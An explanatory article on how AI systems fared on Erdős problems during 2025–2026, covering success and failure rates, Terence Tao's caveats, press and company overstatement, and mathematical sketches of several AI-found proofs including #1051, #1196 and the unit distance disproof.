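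Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". In April, Tao described the pattern to Quanta Magazine as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

### Google DeepMind's 700 attempts

For one system, Aletheia, the failures are public. When Feng and colleagues ran it on 700 open problems in December 2025, they didn't have enough experts to read every answer, so they relied on a checker built into Aletheia that looks for mistakes in each proposed solution. The checker approved 212 answers, but it works in ordinary English, not in Lean, so its approval is more like a referee's opinion than a guarantee.

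People then reviewed the 212. They marked 12 as ambiguous, for example because the question was too open-ended, and graded the other 200.

| Outcome | Answers | Share of the 200 graded | Share of all 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% | 19.6% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 31.5% | 9.0% |
| Correct and answering the intended question | 13 | 6.5% | 1.9% |
| Apparently new, in full or in part | 5 | 2.5% | 0.7% |

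Each row after the second is a subset of the one above it. If the checker has approved an answer, the chance that it really addresses Erdős's question is 6.5 percent (the share of the 200). If someone picks an open problem, the chance that Aletheia can solve it is 1.9 percent (the share of the 700), or 0.7 percent if the solution has to be new.

The counts are probably a little low. Aletheia's checker turned down 488 answers, and a few of those may have been right. Most of the first human readers weren't experts in the relevant fields either. They worked fast to cut the pile to 27 candidates for the specialists, and Feng and colleagues concede that this may have made their judgements noisier. (The final tally of 63 correct answers is larger than 27, presumably because the first readers had already set aside many that were correct but missed the point.)

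The 137 flawed answers are a worse kind of failure than no answer. A user loses some waiting time when a model gives up, but a mathematician can lose an afternoon checking a wrong proof that is confidently written. The team had to read about 14 answers that were wrong or beside the point for every one that correctly answered the intended question.

Feng and colleagues emphasized these figures on Tao's advice. They think the figures are also relevant to the common claim that AI is "accelerating science". They take no position on whether the claim is true, but they point out that people often support it only with cases where AI finished a task faster than a person would have. Those cases omit the time other people spend reading wrong answers, tracking down subtle errors and searching for sources that a model has used without credit. The team is optimistic that the balance between time saved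 and time spent will improve.

### Fifty correct answers to the wrong questions

Of the 63 correct answers, 50 were what Feng and colleagues call "technically valid but mathematically meaningless". Aletheia had interpreted the problems in ways that Erdős can't have intended, which often made them trivial.

In some cases the statement was faulty, as with #124, because Erdős or Bloom's site had left something out. More often, the problem was how the team ran the experiment. Bloom's site explains its conventions for ambiguous technical terms, but the team had not given Aletheia these conventions, so it had to interpret the terms without them.

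One such term is convolution, a way of combining two sequences f and g into a third. The n-th term is the sum of f(a) · g(b) over all pairs with a + b = n in additive convolution, or a · b = n in Dirichlet convolution. Number theorists use both, and a proof about one is usually useless for the other. Another such term is completeness. A set of numbers is complete if every sufficiently large number is a sum of distinct members of the set. In the strong version, this must remain true after removing any finite number of members. That requirement is roughly the difference between the hard and easy versions of #124.

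If its prompt had included the conventions, Aletheia might have solved a few more of the intended problems, or it might still have failed. So although the 50 answers can't count as successes, they don't clearly show that it was unable to solve those problems.

Problem #75 took much more effort to diagnose. It concerns infinite graphs, which are infinite networks of points with some pairs joined. A graph's chromatic number is the smallest number of colours needed to colour its points so that joined points always differ. Erdős asked for a graph with chromatic number ℵ₁, the smallest uncountable infinity, in which every large finite set of points contains many with no two joined. Precisely, for every ε > 0, once n is large enough, any n points must include more than n^(1−ε) with no two joined.

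Aletheia found a 2020 theorem by Chris Lambie-Hanson that gives a graph that needs ℵ₁ colours, but in which any n points need at most log log n + 3 colours (logarithms to base 2). At least n/(log log n + 3) of those n points therefore share a colour, so no two of them are joined. For large n, this is more than n^(1−ε) points, which completes the proof.

After consulting outside experts, the team learned that Erdős wanted a graph with only ℵ₁ points as well as ℵ₁ colours. He stated the problem correctly in 1982 and in one 1995 paper but misstated it in another, which Bloom's site copied accurately. The team did not count #75 among the 13.

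### Why the literature search took longest

Unlike checking a proof, searching for earlier solutions has no natural end, because failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. An earlier solution may use different vocabulary or be a special case of a more general theorem. The team's count of new solutions fell during its own searches and again when it sent the solutions privately to outside specialists.

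For five of the 13 problems, Aletheia itself found the answer in the literature: #333, #591, #705, #992 and #1105. For three more, #397, #659 and #1089, it produced a solution and people later found an older one. The other five solutions seemed new when the team published. Aletheia solved #652 and #1051 completely, and one part each of #654, #935 and #1040.

Even "new" could mean very little, as #935 shows. The powerful part of a number is what remains after you drop every prime that divides it only once, so the powerful part of 90 = 2 × 3² × 5 is 9. One of the problem's three questions is whether the powerful part of n(n + 1)(n + 2), divided by n², can be as large as you like. (The question also covers longer runs of consecutive numbers, but these follow from the run of three.)

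Aletheia used the equation x² − 8y² = 1, which has infinitely many solutions in whole numbers. Each solution gives consecutive numbers n = 8y² and n + 1 = x², neither of which has a prime that divides it exactly once, and their product exceeds n². Aletheia then proved that, among these cases, n + 2 can be divisible by the square of an arbitrarily large prime. With y = 35 and x = 99, for example, n is 9,800 and n + 2 is 9,802 = 2 × 13² × 29, so the ratio is more than 169. Feng and colleagues write that this argument is "certainly well-known to experts" and at the level of a graduate exercise. They still list it as new because they found no earlier solution to this part of the problem.

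The Aletheia team concludes that the problems Aletheia dealt with were open "through obscurity rather than difficulty". Eight were open only because Bloom's site didn't list an existing solution, and the team thinks the right expert could easily have solved the rest. This conclusion doesn't cover the other 687 problems on the list, many of which are just as obscure.

### Problem #1051

Feng and colleagues think more highly of #1051. Take whole numbers a₁ < a₂ < a₃ < … that grow extremely fast. For some c > 1, aₙ must be at least c^(2ⁿ) from some point on, so the number of digits grows at least as fast as repeated doubling. Erdős and Graham asked whether the sum

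1/(a₁a₂) + 1/(a₂a₃) + 1/(a₃a₄) + …

is then always irrational. Aletheia proved that it is.

Suppose the sum were a fraction p/q. Let Pₙ be the product a₁a₂…aₙ, and let Rₙ be the part of the sum from 1/(aₙaₙ₊₁) onwards. Multiplying the whole sum by q · Pₙ gives a whole number. Multiplying each term before Rₙ by q · Pₙ also gives a whole number, because aₖaₖ₊₁ divides Pₙ whenever k is less than n. The difference, q · Pₙ · Rₙ, is therefore a whole number too, and because it is positive, it is at least 1. The rest of the proof shows that for large n it would have to be less than 1.

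For example, if aₙ = 2^(2ⁿ), the numbers are 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on. Here P₃ is 2¹⁴ and R₃ is barely more than 1/2²⁴, so q would have to be at least about 2¹⁰, or 1,000. One step later, P₄ is 2³⁰ and R₄ is about 1/2⁴⁸, so q would have to be at least about 260,000. This minimum keeps growing, so no fixed q can meet it at every step.

This comparison is harder to make for other sequences, which might grow irregularly, with sudden jumps. Aletheia's proof uses the fraction p/q again to rule out these jumps. Each term 1/(aₖaₖ₊₁) is at most 1/aₖ − 1/aₖ₊₁. When we add these differences, nearly everything cancels, so Rₙ₊₁ is at most 1/aₙ₊₁. If aₙ₊₁ were much larger than q · Pₙ, then q · Pₙ · Rₙ would already be below 1. Every number in the sequence is therefore at most a constant times the product of the earlier ones.

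That restriction forces the growth to be regular, meaning that the 2ⁿ-th root of aₙ approaches a limit L greater than 1. For large n, Pₙ is then roughly L^(2·2ⁿ) and Rₙ roughly L^(−3·2ⁿ), as in the example, where L is 2. Their product shrinks towards zero, even when multiplied by q.

Feng and colleagues recognize classical ideas in this proof but no specific human argument behind it. Earlier papers addressed closely related problems but did not solve this one. Feng and colleagues "tentatively believe" that the proof is an early example of an AI system autonomously solving a "slightly non-trivial" open Erdős problem of mild wider interest. Barreto translated the proof into Lean. Five mathematicians, working with Aletheia and another Gemini system, then generalized the result in a research paper. The follow-up counts in the proof's favour, although four of the five were on the Google DeepMind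 team.

### The Ivanisvili–Seven database

GPT-5.2 Pro's failures are harder to count. Paata Ivanisvili suggested a public database of attempts, which Mehmet Mars Seven hosts online. It covers Erdős problems and MathOverflow questions. *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, the database's own description, says that most attempts are by GPT-5.2 Pro and that contributors may also submit answers from comparable models such as Gemini Deep Think and Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 Pro's solution to #652 first appeared in the database.

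The status "solved" means only that the model claimed to have a solution, so counting those entries won't show how often AI failed. Volunteers add separate review labels, some of which closely match Google DeepMind's categories. "Technicality" is for an answer that fits the wording but not the intended problem, and "known" is for a result that somebody had already found. "Accepted" means a reviewer has verified the solution, with a citation. Other labels include "incorrect", "partial", "plausible" and "unreviewed".

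The success rate depends on which labels count as successes. Strictly, only "accepted" should, but an unreviewed answer might also be right, and "plausible" covers any promising answer that nobody has finished checking. The description also omits the total number of attempts. Because outsiders can contribute, the attempts may differ in prompts or effort, and a contributor who submits only promising answers would reintroduce some of the reporting bias. The database is still far better than announcements alone because anyone can read the failures in it.

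Tao's 17 January post links to the database and introduces the rate of one to two percent with the words "As one can see", so he was reading the figure off the entries rather than making a second measurement. The Decoder credits the same rate to the database, so its report adds no independent evidence.

Aletheia provides separate evidence, from a different company's model in a run that ended more than five weeks before Tao's post. Its success rate was 1.9 percent counting solutions found in the existing literature, which is within Tao's range, and 0.7 percent counting only new solutions, which is slightly below it. The agreement is reassuring but loose, because the two projects define success differently. They also drew on the same list, so they had the same easy problems available.

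In March Tao told Patel that "whenever we do a systematic study", the success rate on any given problem is "maybe 1 or 2%". He said he knew of three attempts to run frontier models on every problem on the list. He didn't name them, but Aletheia was probably one, in which case his figure isn't independent of Google DeepMind's study.

A search done entirely in Lean gave a similar result. Adamczewski and Bloom report that George Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an agent on all 353 Erdős statements that volunteers had formalized at the time, and that it resolved nine (2.5 percent). But several of the statements were variants or parts of a single problem, and the agent unambiguously settled only four whole problems.

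### Tao's congress lecture

Tao returned to the quality of the evidence in July 2026, in a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians. He mainly discussed what mathematicians should want from AI, and asked the audience to assume for the sake of argument that the tools would soon be capable. But in the essay based on the lecture, *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026), he first explains why the existing evidence isn't enough to determine how capable they are.

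Tao writes that most of the evidence did not come from controlled conditions. He mentions non-scientific incentives as well as reporting bias, which he had already warned about on his wiki. He also says people often don't disclose how many attempts were made, how much computing was used, how much people helped, or how much of the solution was already in the literature, as it was for #397. Human help matters for a case like #728, where forum members first had to work out a sensible question. Tao adds that people sometimes confuse whether a claim about AI is true with whether they would like it to be.

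Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody had compared different models on the same problems, and they designed Epoch AI's benchmark of harder Erdős problems partly to make that comparison.

Tao cites First Proof as an example of better evidence. In this project, mathematicians contribute research problems they have solved but never posted online. In its second round, four AI systems attempted ten problems, using models that were publicly available in late May 2026. Expert referees graded the answers without knowing who had written them. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars each.

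The 70 percent on First Proof isn't comparable to the one or two percent on the Erdős problems. Every First Proof problem had a short proof that somebody already knew, whereas an open Erdős problem may have no short proof. The 70 percent also includes every problem that at least one of the four systems solved. The First Proof models were newer too, and these figures don't show how much of the difference that explains.

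### What the low rate shows

The one or two percent success rate is better understood as the share of listed problems the models could solve than as the chance that any given attempt would succeed. If every attempt had an independent 2 percent chance, 50 attempts on the same problem would solve it about 64 percent of the time, and patient users could have solved most of the list. But different systems kept solving the same problems, and by March, Tao said, pure AI solutions had stopped appearing, "not for lack of trying". For nearly all the other problems, including many that hardly anyone had studied, another attempt with the same tools was unlikely to help.

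That supports Tao's judgement that AI tools couldn't solve the typical Erdős problem in January. Even a 1 percent success rate can still be worthwhile when attempts take little time or money and somebody is willing to check the answers.

The same figure gives little guidance about later models. In Tao's picture of walls in the dark, a machine that can jump two metres clears the walls below that height, but we can't tell from its record how many walls are slightly higher. A modest improvement would bring many more solutions if hundreds of walls were just out of reach, but almost none if the next ones were a mile high. The same model would also score lower on a second run once the site had marked the easy problems as solved, even though the model hadn't become any worse.

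The rate soon changed. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems from across mathematics, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). In *Math 2.0* (2026), lecture slides from the same month, Tao wrote that people with enough computing power could now quickly solve many open problems "previously thought difficult". He added that most problems at the frontier remained unsolved "even with massive computational expenditure".

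## How did the press and AI companies use Tao's description?

People promoting the January results quoted Tao's praise and mostly left out his caveats. Reporters often included both, but put the caveats lower in the article, as qualifications to a success story. The fruit metaphor appeared less often than either. The Neuron printed it on 12 January and Quanta Magazine in April, while the New York Times, The Decoder and Scientific American covered the results in between without it.

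### What the companies announced

By January, OpenAI needed someone outside the company to vouch for its mathematical results, after a mistaken claim in October. Kevin Weil, its vice president of science, had written that GPT-5 "just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdos problems". He deleted the post after people pointed out that the solutions were in old papers. Metz quotes it in *AI technology has solved something not even the smartest humans can*.

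Harmonic had also made strong claims. After Aristotle proved the weakened version of #124 in November, the company's co-founder Vlad Tenev wrote on X, "Mathematical superintelligence is getting closer by the minute." Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* (2025) quoted the post. The article correctly described the result as a proof of a variant of #124, but its headline left this out.

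On 9 January Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, posted about #728 on X. According to Blockchain.News' *GPT-5.2 Pro Achieves First LLM Solve of Erdős Problem*, he announced that Tao had confirmed the first solution of an Erdős problem by GPT-5.2 Pro entirely on its own. Some of that may be the site's paraphrase, but Tao's own wording was more qualified. He wrote "more or less autonomously", mentioned the feedback after a first attempt, and added that people had located "similar results proven by similar methods". The word "confirmed" also makes one mathematician's informal post sound like an official ruling.

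Blockchain.News suggested that traders watch AI-related shares and cryptocurrencies for moves driven by sentiment, but told them not to rely on headlines alone.

OpenAI and Harmonic divided the credit for #728 differently. Brockman's post reportedly credited only GPT-5.2 Pro. According to Metz, Harmonic said that Aristotle had solved the problem with help from a collaborator, GPT-5.2 Pro. Harmonic's description nearly reverses the roles, because GPT-5.2 Pro produced the mathematical argument, and Aristotle repaired it and translated it into Lean.

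OpenAI used vaguer wording on its own website. *GPT-5.2 for science and math* describes the company's models as regularly "contributing solutions" to unsolved questions, which could mean anything from providing a useful reference to producing a complete proof. The page's main example is a problem in statistical learning theory that GPT-5.2 Pro "helped resolve", a modest claim that is easier to defend than Weil's.

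In August, Quanta Magazine called the Erdős solutions "a series of PR coups" for the technology companies. That publicity came largely from the efforts of outsiders such as Barreto, Price and Somani, who prompted the models in their own time. Outsiders did most of the work behind the early solutions. Bloom told the magazine he was surprised that hobbyists and undergraduates using publicly available models had produced most of the new results, even though OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several startups were paying attention to the problems and had stronger internal models.

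### 12 January: The Neuron and eWeek

eWeek reprinted Grant Harvey's piece from The Neuron as "GPT-5.2 Just Solved a 30-Year Math Problem". The number is wrong. Erdős and Graham asked the question, #397, in 1980, so it was about 46 years old. Harvey mentions that Erdős died in 1996, and whoever wrote the headline seems to have counted from there.

Readers couldn't have learned much from the problem's age anyway, as Tao's wiki warns, but Harvey's opening suggests otherwise. He asks readers to imagine problems "so hard they’ve stumped mathematicians for decades" and then says that GPT-5.2 Pro has solved one.

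Harvey lists reasons to call the result a milestone, then introduces Tao's caveat with "The catch?" He summarizes the caveat fairly, but then adds two test scores, 77 percent on competition mathematics and 25 percent on open-ended research, without naming either test, so readers can't tell what the 25 percent measures.

But the article ends by encouraging professionals to try AI on their own field's "nagging challenges everyone knows about, but nobody’s solved". If Tao is right, those are the wrong problems to choose, since the January problems were within reach largely because hardly anyone knew about them.

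The other mistake is about originality. Harvey contrasts the January results with the October episode and writes that Tao "says these are original proofs". For #728, Tao had said only that, to the best of his knowledge, nobody had found an earlier solution. For #397, the problem in the headline, the claim of originality turned out to be false, because a variant had appeared in China's 2012 olympiad selection test. eWeek's version has no correction.

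### The New York Times report

The New York Times published Cade Metz's report on 14 January. Its original headline was "Can A.I. Generate New Ideas?", according to the New Savanna blog post *Can AI generate new mathematical ideas?* (2026). The Nightly, an Australian news site, reprinted the report and said in a new headline that AI had solved something even the smartest humans can't.

The article's text doesn't support that headline. Metz writes in his third paragraph that some experts thought the solution was "not very different from earlier work done by human mathematicians". That was accurate, because the proof of #728 closely resembles Pomerance's 2015 argument. The Nightly also reported that AI had solved an "equation", though #728 is a question about divisibility.

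Metz himself says little about how hard #728 was. He begins with elite mathematicians struggling for decades with Erdős's "thorny problems". He later notes that some are enormously difficult and others easier, but he doesn't say where #728 falls, and his example is a famous unsolved problem, whether 4/n is always a sum of three fractions of the form 1/x. A reader could easily conclude that #728 was one of the thorny ones and that a sensible version of it had existed for decades rather than months.

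He also calls Barreto and Price "two mathematicians in Britain", which makes them sound more expert than they were. Barreto was an undergraduate, and Price had no training in mathematics beyond some at college. The description leaves out their inexperience, which is one of the more surprising facts in the AI's favour.

Tao is harsher in the Times than in any of his posts. He compares the AI to "a really clever student who has memorised everything for the test" but lacks a deep understanding, and says it has enough background knowledge to "fake actual understanding". This is consistent with his view that AI was good at applying known methods. Still, "memorised" is an unfortunate word for #728, because it suggests that the model had seen the answer, and nobody has found an earlier solution it could have seen. Only days earlier, Tao had called the same result evidence of a "genuine increase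 in capability". People who read only Brockman's post would have had quite a different idea of Tao's view from those who read only the Times quotation.

The report changed again when New Savanna posted a summary written by Anthropic's model Claude. The summary credited Harmonic with solving the problem "using OpenAI's GPT-5 technology" and slightly altered Tao's comparison while keeping it in quotation marks.

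### The Decoder's account of the caveats

The Decoder gave the caveats the most space. The headline of its article on #728 included both Tao's praise and his warning, ending with the words "warns the win says more about speed than difficulty". This combines two separate points. Tao's remark about speed referred to how fast people could now write and rewrite an explanation of a proof, while his warnings about difficulty were on his wiki. Someone who read only the headline would probably think he was impressed by how fast GPT-5.2 Pro had solved the problem.

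The article clears this up and covers Tao's caveats about neglected problems, unreported failures and the selection effect. Neither Harvey nor Metz mentions that the problems had been neglected, which is the part of Tao's view that best explains how a chatbot could solve a problem that mathematicians hadn't.

In a mid-January report, TechCrunch took its numbers from Tao's wiki, including the count of eight problems on which AI had made meaningful autonomous progress.

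### After the earlier solution to #281

Tao's praise for the solution to #281 was outdated almost immediately. According to Blockchain.News' *GPT-5.2 Pro Solves Open Erdős Problem #281*, Brockman posted on 18 January that Somani had solved the problem with GPT-5.2 Pro and that no earlier solution was known. He quoted Tao calling it "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem. By the next day, Tao had published a blog post about Rogers's theorem, which is part of an earlier solution.

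News reports kept using the first version. On the afternoon of 19 January, the Azerbaijani site tech.az published *Mathematicians confirm that GPT-5.2 Pro solves Erdös problem* (Hüseynzadə, 2026). The article called #281 an open problem and cited Tao's remark about an "unambiguous instance" as evidence that mathematicians had confirmed the solution. Mathematicians had confirmed that the proof was correct, but Tao's remark had also been about whether the result was new, which was a separate question.

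The Decoder's report on #281 is harder to excuse because it mentions earlier proofs, but only as a possible influence on the model. It never says that the answer already followed from published theorems, which was the important news whether or not those theorems had influenced GPT-5.2 Pro. The article has no correction notice. It covers the failures much better, and includes them in the headline alongside the success.

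Tao's statement included a "perhaps" from the start, and he later corrected it by moving #281 down a section on his wiki. But people who had seen his words in a post by Brockman had no particular reason to look there.

### "About 100" solved problems

In February, Scientific American reported, citing Tao's wiki, that AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column since October. It said most of this help was "a kind of souped-up literature search". In many other cases, models had combined existing theorems, often in conversation with a mathematician. The magazine counted at least two original proofs of unsolved problems that models had produced with little human input.

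Problem #94 is typical of the literature searches. The site marked it as solved on 5 December because of a 1995 paper by Lefmann and Thiele. In *The Erdős Gap*, Kowal quotes the comment in which Boris Alexeev connected the paper to the problem: "These references were located by ChatGPT." The search was useful to anyone who cared about #94, but humans had done all the mathematics 30 years earlier.

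The figure of 100 also looks too high. Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era* tracks changes in the problem database and counts all solutions, whether human or AI.

| What the number counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Net growth in solved problems, October to January | 97 |
| Existing problems newly marked as solved, October to January | 80 |
| Problems added to the database as already solved, October to January | 24 |
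| Problems with meaningful autonomous AI progress, mid-January | 8 |
| Original AI proofs with little human input, February | At least 2 |

The first three rows come from Willems's monthly totals. (The 80 and the 24 add up to 104, but six problems lost their solved status and one left the database.) Only 80 existing problems changed to solved in those four months by any means, and including all of February would bring this to 88, so AI can't have been responsible for 100 of them.

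The discrepancy has two likely explanations. Tao's wiki may have included AI contributions that didn't change a problem's status, such as partial solutions. Or someone may have used the growth in the solved total, which was almost exactly 100, without subtracting the problems that were already solved when they entered the database. The snapshots Willems uses could also have missed a few changes, though probably not enough to explain the whole difference.

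Even so, the number of problems marked as solved on the site rose from between five and six a month over the 20 months to August 2025 (111 in total) to an average of 20 a month from October to January. Some of that increase must be due to people, since Bloom's new comment function had given them a place to post references and check each other's arguments.

The last two rows of the table matter far more than the first for judging whether AI could do original mathematics. Repeating "about 100" as the number of problems AI had solved would have overstated the autonomous results at least tenfold. Scientific American didn't do this, and its cautious headline, "Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math? It depends", suited what followed.

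### April: Tao in Quanta Magazine

By April the fruit metaphor was being used beyond the Erdős problems. Quanta Magazine reported Tao's comment that current models were good at searching big lists for low-hanging fruit just after describing AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes programs and gradually improves them to search for better mathematical constructions. Tao and three colleagues had tried it on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known result on 23, equalled it on 36, and fell short on the remaining eight.

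Some of those results were fairly hard. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the four, thought an expert in the right field might have needed a few months to get any one of them. In February, Tao gave The Atlantic an estimate of half a day for the autonomous Erdős solutions. So "low-hanging" in the April article is closer to meaning that a machine can reach the result quickly and that no person has wanted to spend the time. It can't mean easy in the sense that fits #397.

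Tao also told Quanta Magazine why clearing easy problems might be important. Mathematicians have traditionally studied one problem at a time, but with AI, he said, they could solve thousands at once and "start doing statistical studies". The problems' easiness, which in the January reports was a reason to be less impressed, was here part of a new way of doing research in which the number of problems matters as well as their depth.

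The article's headline, "The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived", is much bolder than Tao's warning in the same article about unreported failures. The text is more balanced, saying no single result so far was a world-beating breakthrough and quoting Tao as saying the AI tools were "nowhere near the Mount Everests of math".

### Was Tao too generous or too harsh?

Daniel Litt rated the solutions lower than Tao did. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, he put the open problems that AI had resolved at about the level of an easy or middling problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Contestants there are school students who get an average of an hour and a half per problem, whereas Tao's estimate was half a day for an expert. Litt's rating fits #397, which had practically been an olympiad problem, but it would underrate #281, which Tao thought a specialist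 in ergodic theory could solve after some thought.

Litt told Scientific American that every individual result had been "vastly overhyped by certain corners of the Internet". The headlines support his claim better than the articles do. Harvey and Metz both included a serious caveat in their articles, but the headlines on the versions in eWeek and The Nightly had none. The factual mistakes, such as calling a rediscovery original or saying that an obscure question had stumped elite mathematicians, also make the achievement look bigger. The report of Tao's "fake actual understanding" is the main example of coverage that could have led readers to underrate it.

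Carlo Pagano, who had worked on the Google DeepMind study, told Scientific American that the Erdős problems "are not great in some sense" and that he wanted tests on questions of broader interest. He had just started a joint position at Google DeepMind, so he had no obvious motive to play the results down.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, agreed that most Erdős problems have no wider implications. But he thought it wrong to call the models "just a search engine", because once or twice one had pointed him to a result that let him prove something he was stuck on. Bloom told Metz that he was impressed, but that he hadn't seen AI generate an idea that people couldn't have had.

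None of these mathematicians really contradicted Tao. Litt was the least impressed of them, but he was also among the most confident about what would come next. In *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, Castelvecchi (2026) reports Litt's view that the sceptics are the ones misjudging the technology's future potential.

In January the caveats had been a reason to discount a result, but when Price obtained a solution to #1196 in the spring, journalists used them as background to a story about a better one. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* said early on that Erdős problems vary greatly in difficulty and that many AI solutions had been less original than they first seemed. Its next paragraph said that this solution was different.

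## Did the description fit what AI solved later in 2026?

Most of the January problems were easy because few people had worked on them and specialists already knew the methods that solved them. In April, Liam Price obtained a solution to a problem that good specialists had worked on without success. By the autumn, AI had solved some of the best-known problems in mathematics.

### Problem #1196

A set of whole numbers is primitive if no number in it divides another. The primes form a primitive set, and so do 6, 10 and 15. Erdős scored each such set by adding up 1/(a log a) over its members a, with natural logarithms. Jared Duker Lichtman, now at Stanford University, proved in 2022 that the primes have the highest possible score, about 1.64.

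In 1966 Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured a smaller upper bound for sets containing only large numbers. If every member is at least x, the score should be at most 1 plus an error that vanishes as x grows. The primes above a million score only about 0.07, but the set of all numbers with exactly k prime factors scores close to 1 when k is large. Lichtman tried to prove this conjecture too but did not succeed. His upper bound of about 1.399, which improved on work by Erdős and others, was still the best in early 2026.

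Price knew none of this history. One Monday afternoon he gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt, and its answer looked right to him. Lichtman told Scientific American that the raw proof was "actually quite poor" and that an expert had to work out what it meant.

Price and Lichtman then wrote *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) with six others, including Tao, Barreto and Boris Alexeev, who had joined OpenAI. One version of the proof uses flows through a network. Each whole number n can be thought of as a junction in a system of water pipes, with 1/(n log n) litres a second flowing out of it to smaller numbers that divide n. If q is a power of a prime p and q divides n, a share of log p/log n goes to n/q. From 12, for example, 28 percent flows to each of 6 and 3, and 44 percent flows to 4. The shares add up to 1 because log n is the sum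 of the logarithms of n's prime factors, counted with repetition.

Each junction also receives water from its multiples, and the inflow at n is almost exactly 1/(n log n) as well, so the water passes through without building up.

Let A be a primitive set whose members are all at least x, and let R consist of A and all divisors of its members that are at least x. No member of A has a larger multiple in R, because that member would then divide another member of A. All the water reaching A therefore comes from outside R, and the amount is close to A's score. Nearly the same amount must leave R, and it can only go to numbers below x. But each number m below x receives only about 1/(m log x) from the numbers at or above x. The sum of 1/m over all m below x is about log x, so together they receive about 1, and A's score can't be much larger than that.

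Since Erdős's first paper on the subject in 1935, researchers had in effect used a different network, in which all the water from n flows to n divided by its largest prime factor. From 12 it flows to 4, then 2, then 1. This network can't produce the right bound, because Lichtman had already found that the conjecture fails by a factor of about 1.78 for sets that only have to avoid divisions along these routes.

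Tao told Scientific American that the people who looked at Erdős problem #1196 "just collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". Everyone had begun with the same standard sequence of moves. GPT-5.4 Pro began with the formula for log n, which number theorists learn early but had never applied to this type of question. Tao thought the problem was "maybe easier than expected" and that there had been some kind of mental block.

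The "lowest hanging fruit" label from January only half fits #1196. The proof is short and uses familiar tools, but the problem was not neglected, and the method was not standard among people who studied primitive sets. Pomerance could explain within a week how his old method should settle #728, while Lichtman, who was about as well placed to solve #1196, had tried and failed. Half a day of an expert's time is plainly too low an estimate for #1196.

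Alexeev and colleagues also use the method to prove a second conjecture from 1966 (#1217), to give a shorter proof of Lichtman's 2022 theorem, and to prove a corrected version of a conjecture by William Banks and Greg Martin that specialists had regarded as a master theorem for the area. A separate run of GPT-5.4 Pro had found a proof of #1217, and people supplied more of the ideas for some of the other results. The method has not worked on a related question, #143, so far because it concerns real numbers, which have no comparable network of divisors. In April Tao said the long-term significance was not yet clear.

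### The unit distance problem

On 20 May OpenAI announced that an internal model had refuted one of Erdős's favourite conjectures, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. Erdős posed the question in 1946 and believed that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n. More precisely, he believed that for any δ > 0 it is at most n^(1+δ) once n is large enough. He later offered $500 for a proof or disproof.

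The unit distance problem had not been neglected. Nine mathematicians discuss the result in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). One of them, Noga Alon of Princeton University, believes that everyone working in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. Bloom's site lists 14 places where Erdős discussed it.

Erdős's own construction was a square grid. A point well inside the grid has 8 others at distance √5, because 5 = 1² + 2² and there are 8 ways to move 1 step along one axis and 2 along the other. It has 16 at distance √65 and 32 at distance √1,105. Here 65 = 5 × 13 and 1,105 = 5 × 13 × 17, and each new prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 doubles the count. Shrinking the grid until the chosen distance is 1 gives many unit distances. But the primes keep getting larger, so the grid has to grow quickly, and the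 count stays within the limit Erdős conjectured.

OpenAI's model kept the primes fixed and changed the number system. We can treat the points of a square grid as complex numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. Algebraic number theorists study larger systems of this kind, in which each number has f complex coordinates instead of one. In suitable systems, a single prime such as 101 splits into f pairs of factors, and each pair acts much like a new prime in Erdős's grid. The number of steps of length 1 can then grow exponentially with f, without using larger primes.

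This only works if the numbers in the system don't become too thinly spread as f increases. In the 1960s Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed how to build infinite sequences of systems that avoid this. Finally, keeping just one coordinate of each number gives points in the plane. Both the number of points and the number of unit distances per point grow exponentially with f, so the number of unit distances per point is at least a fixed power of the number of points, and the conjecture is false. That power is tiny in one explicit version by Alon and colleagues, where n points have about n^(1+ε) unit distances and ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Mathematicians improved the result substantially within weeks.

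Some specialists explained why people had missed this. Will Sawin pointed out that if you pick any one of these larger systems and use more and more primes, as Erdős did, you get exactly Erdős's bound again, so nothing suggests that changing the system would help. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample himself and thought of letting the number of coordinates grow, but he found this "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

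Bloom says a person would have needed to spend a lot of time on the problem, try seriously to disprove the conjecture even though Erdős believed it, persist with other number systems, and know the relevant theory well enough to finish. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks the experts who wrote the remarks could have found a counterexample if somebody had assembled them a month earlier and asked for one. But without the AI's proof, there would have been no reason to assemble them.

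Daniel Litt, who had compared the earlier solutions to olympiad problems, called this the first autonomous AI result that he found exciting in itself. But he also used the phrase "low-hanging fruit" for well-known problems, like this one, that turn out to have a fairly short and clever solution. He suggested that such problems may stay unsolved because people have fixed on a wrong belief or a poor approach, or because the solution needs ideas from an area that few of them know.

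This use of the phrase is very different from the one in January. It describes the length of the finished argument, not how much effort had gone into finding one. Tsimerman warned in the same paper that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once they have seen it. His own failed attempt is better evidence of the difficulty than anyone's impression of the finished proof. Timothy Gowers suspected that a fairly short list of hints would have guided an expert to the counterexample, but he would still have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation.

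Bloom thought some geometers might be a little disappointed that the construction brought no powerful new geometric tools, but mathematicians soon built on it. Bloom, Sawin and two colleagues used related techniques to disprove Erdős's sum-product conjecture for real numbers, which says roughly that a set of numbers can't have both few different sums and few different products. The version for whole numbers remains open.

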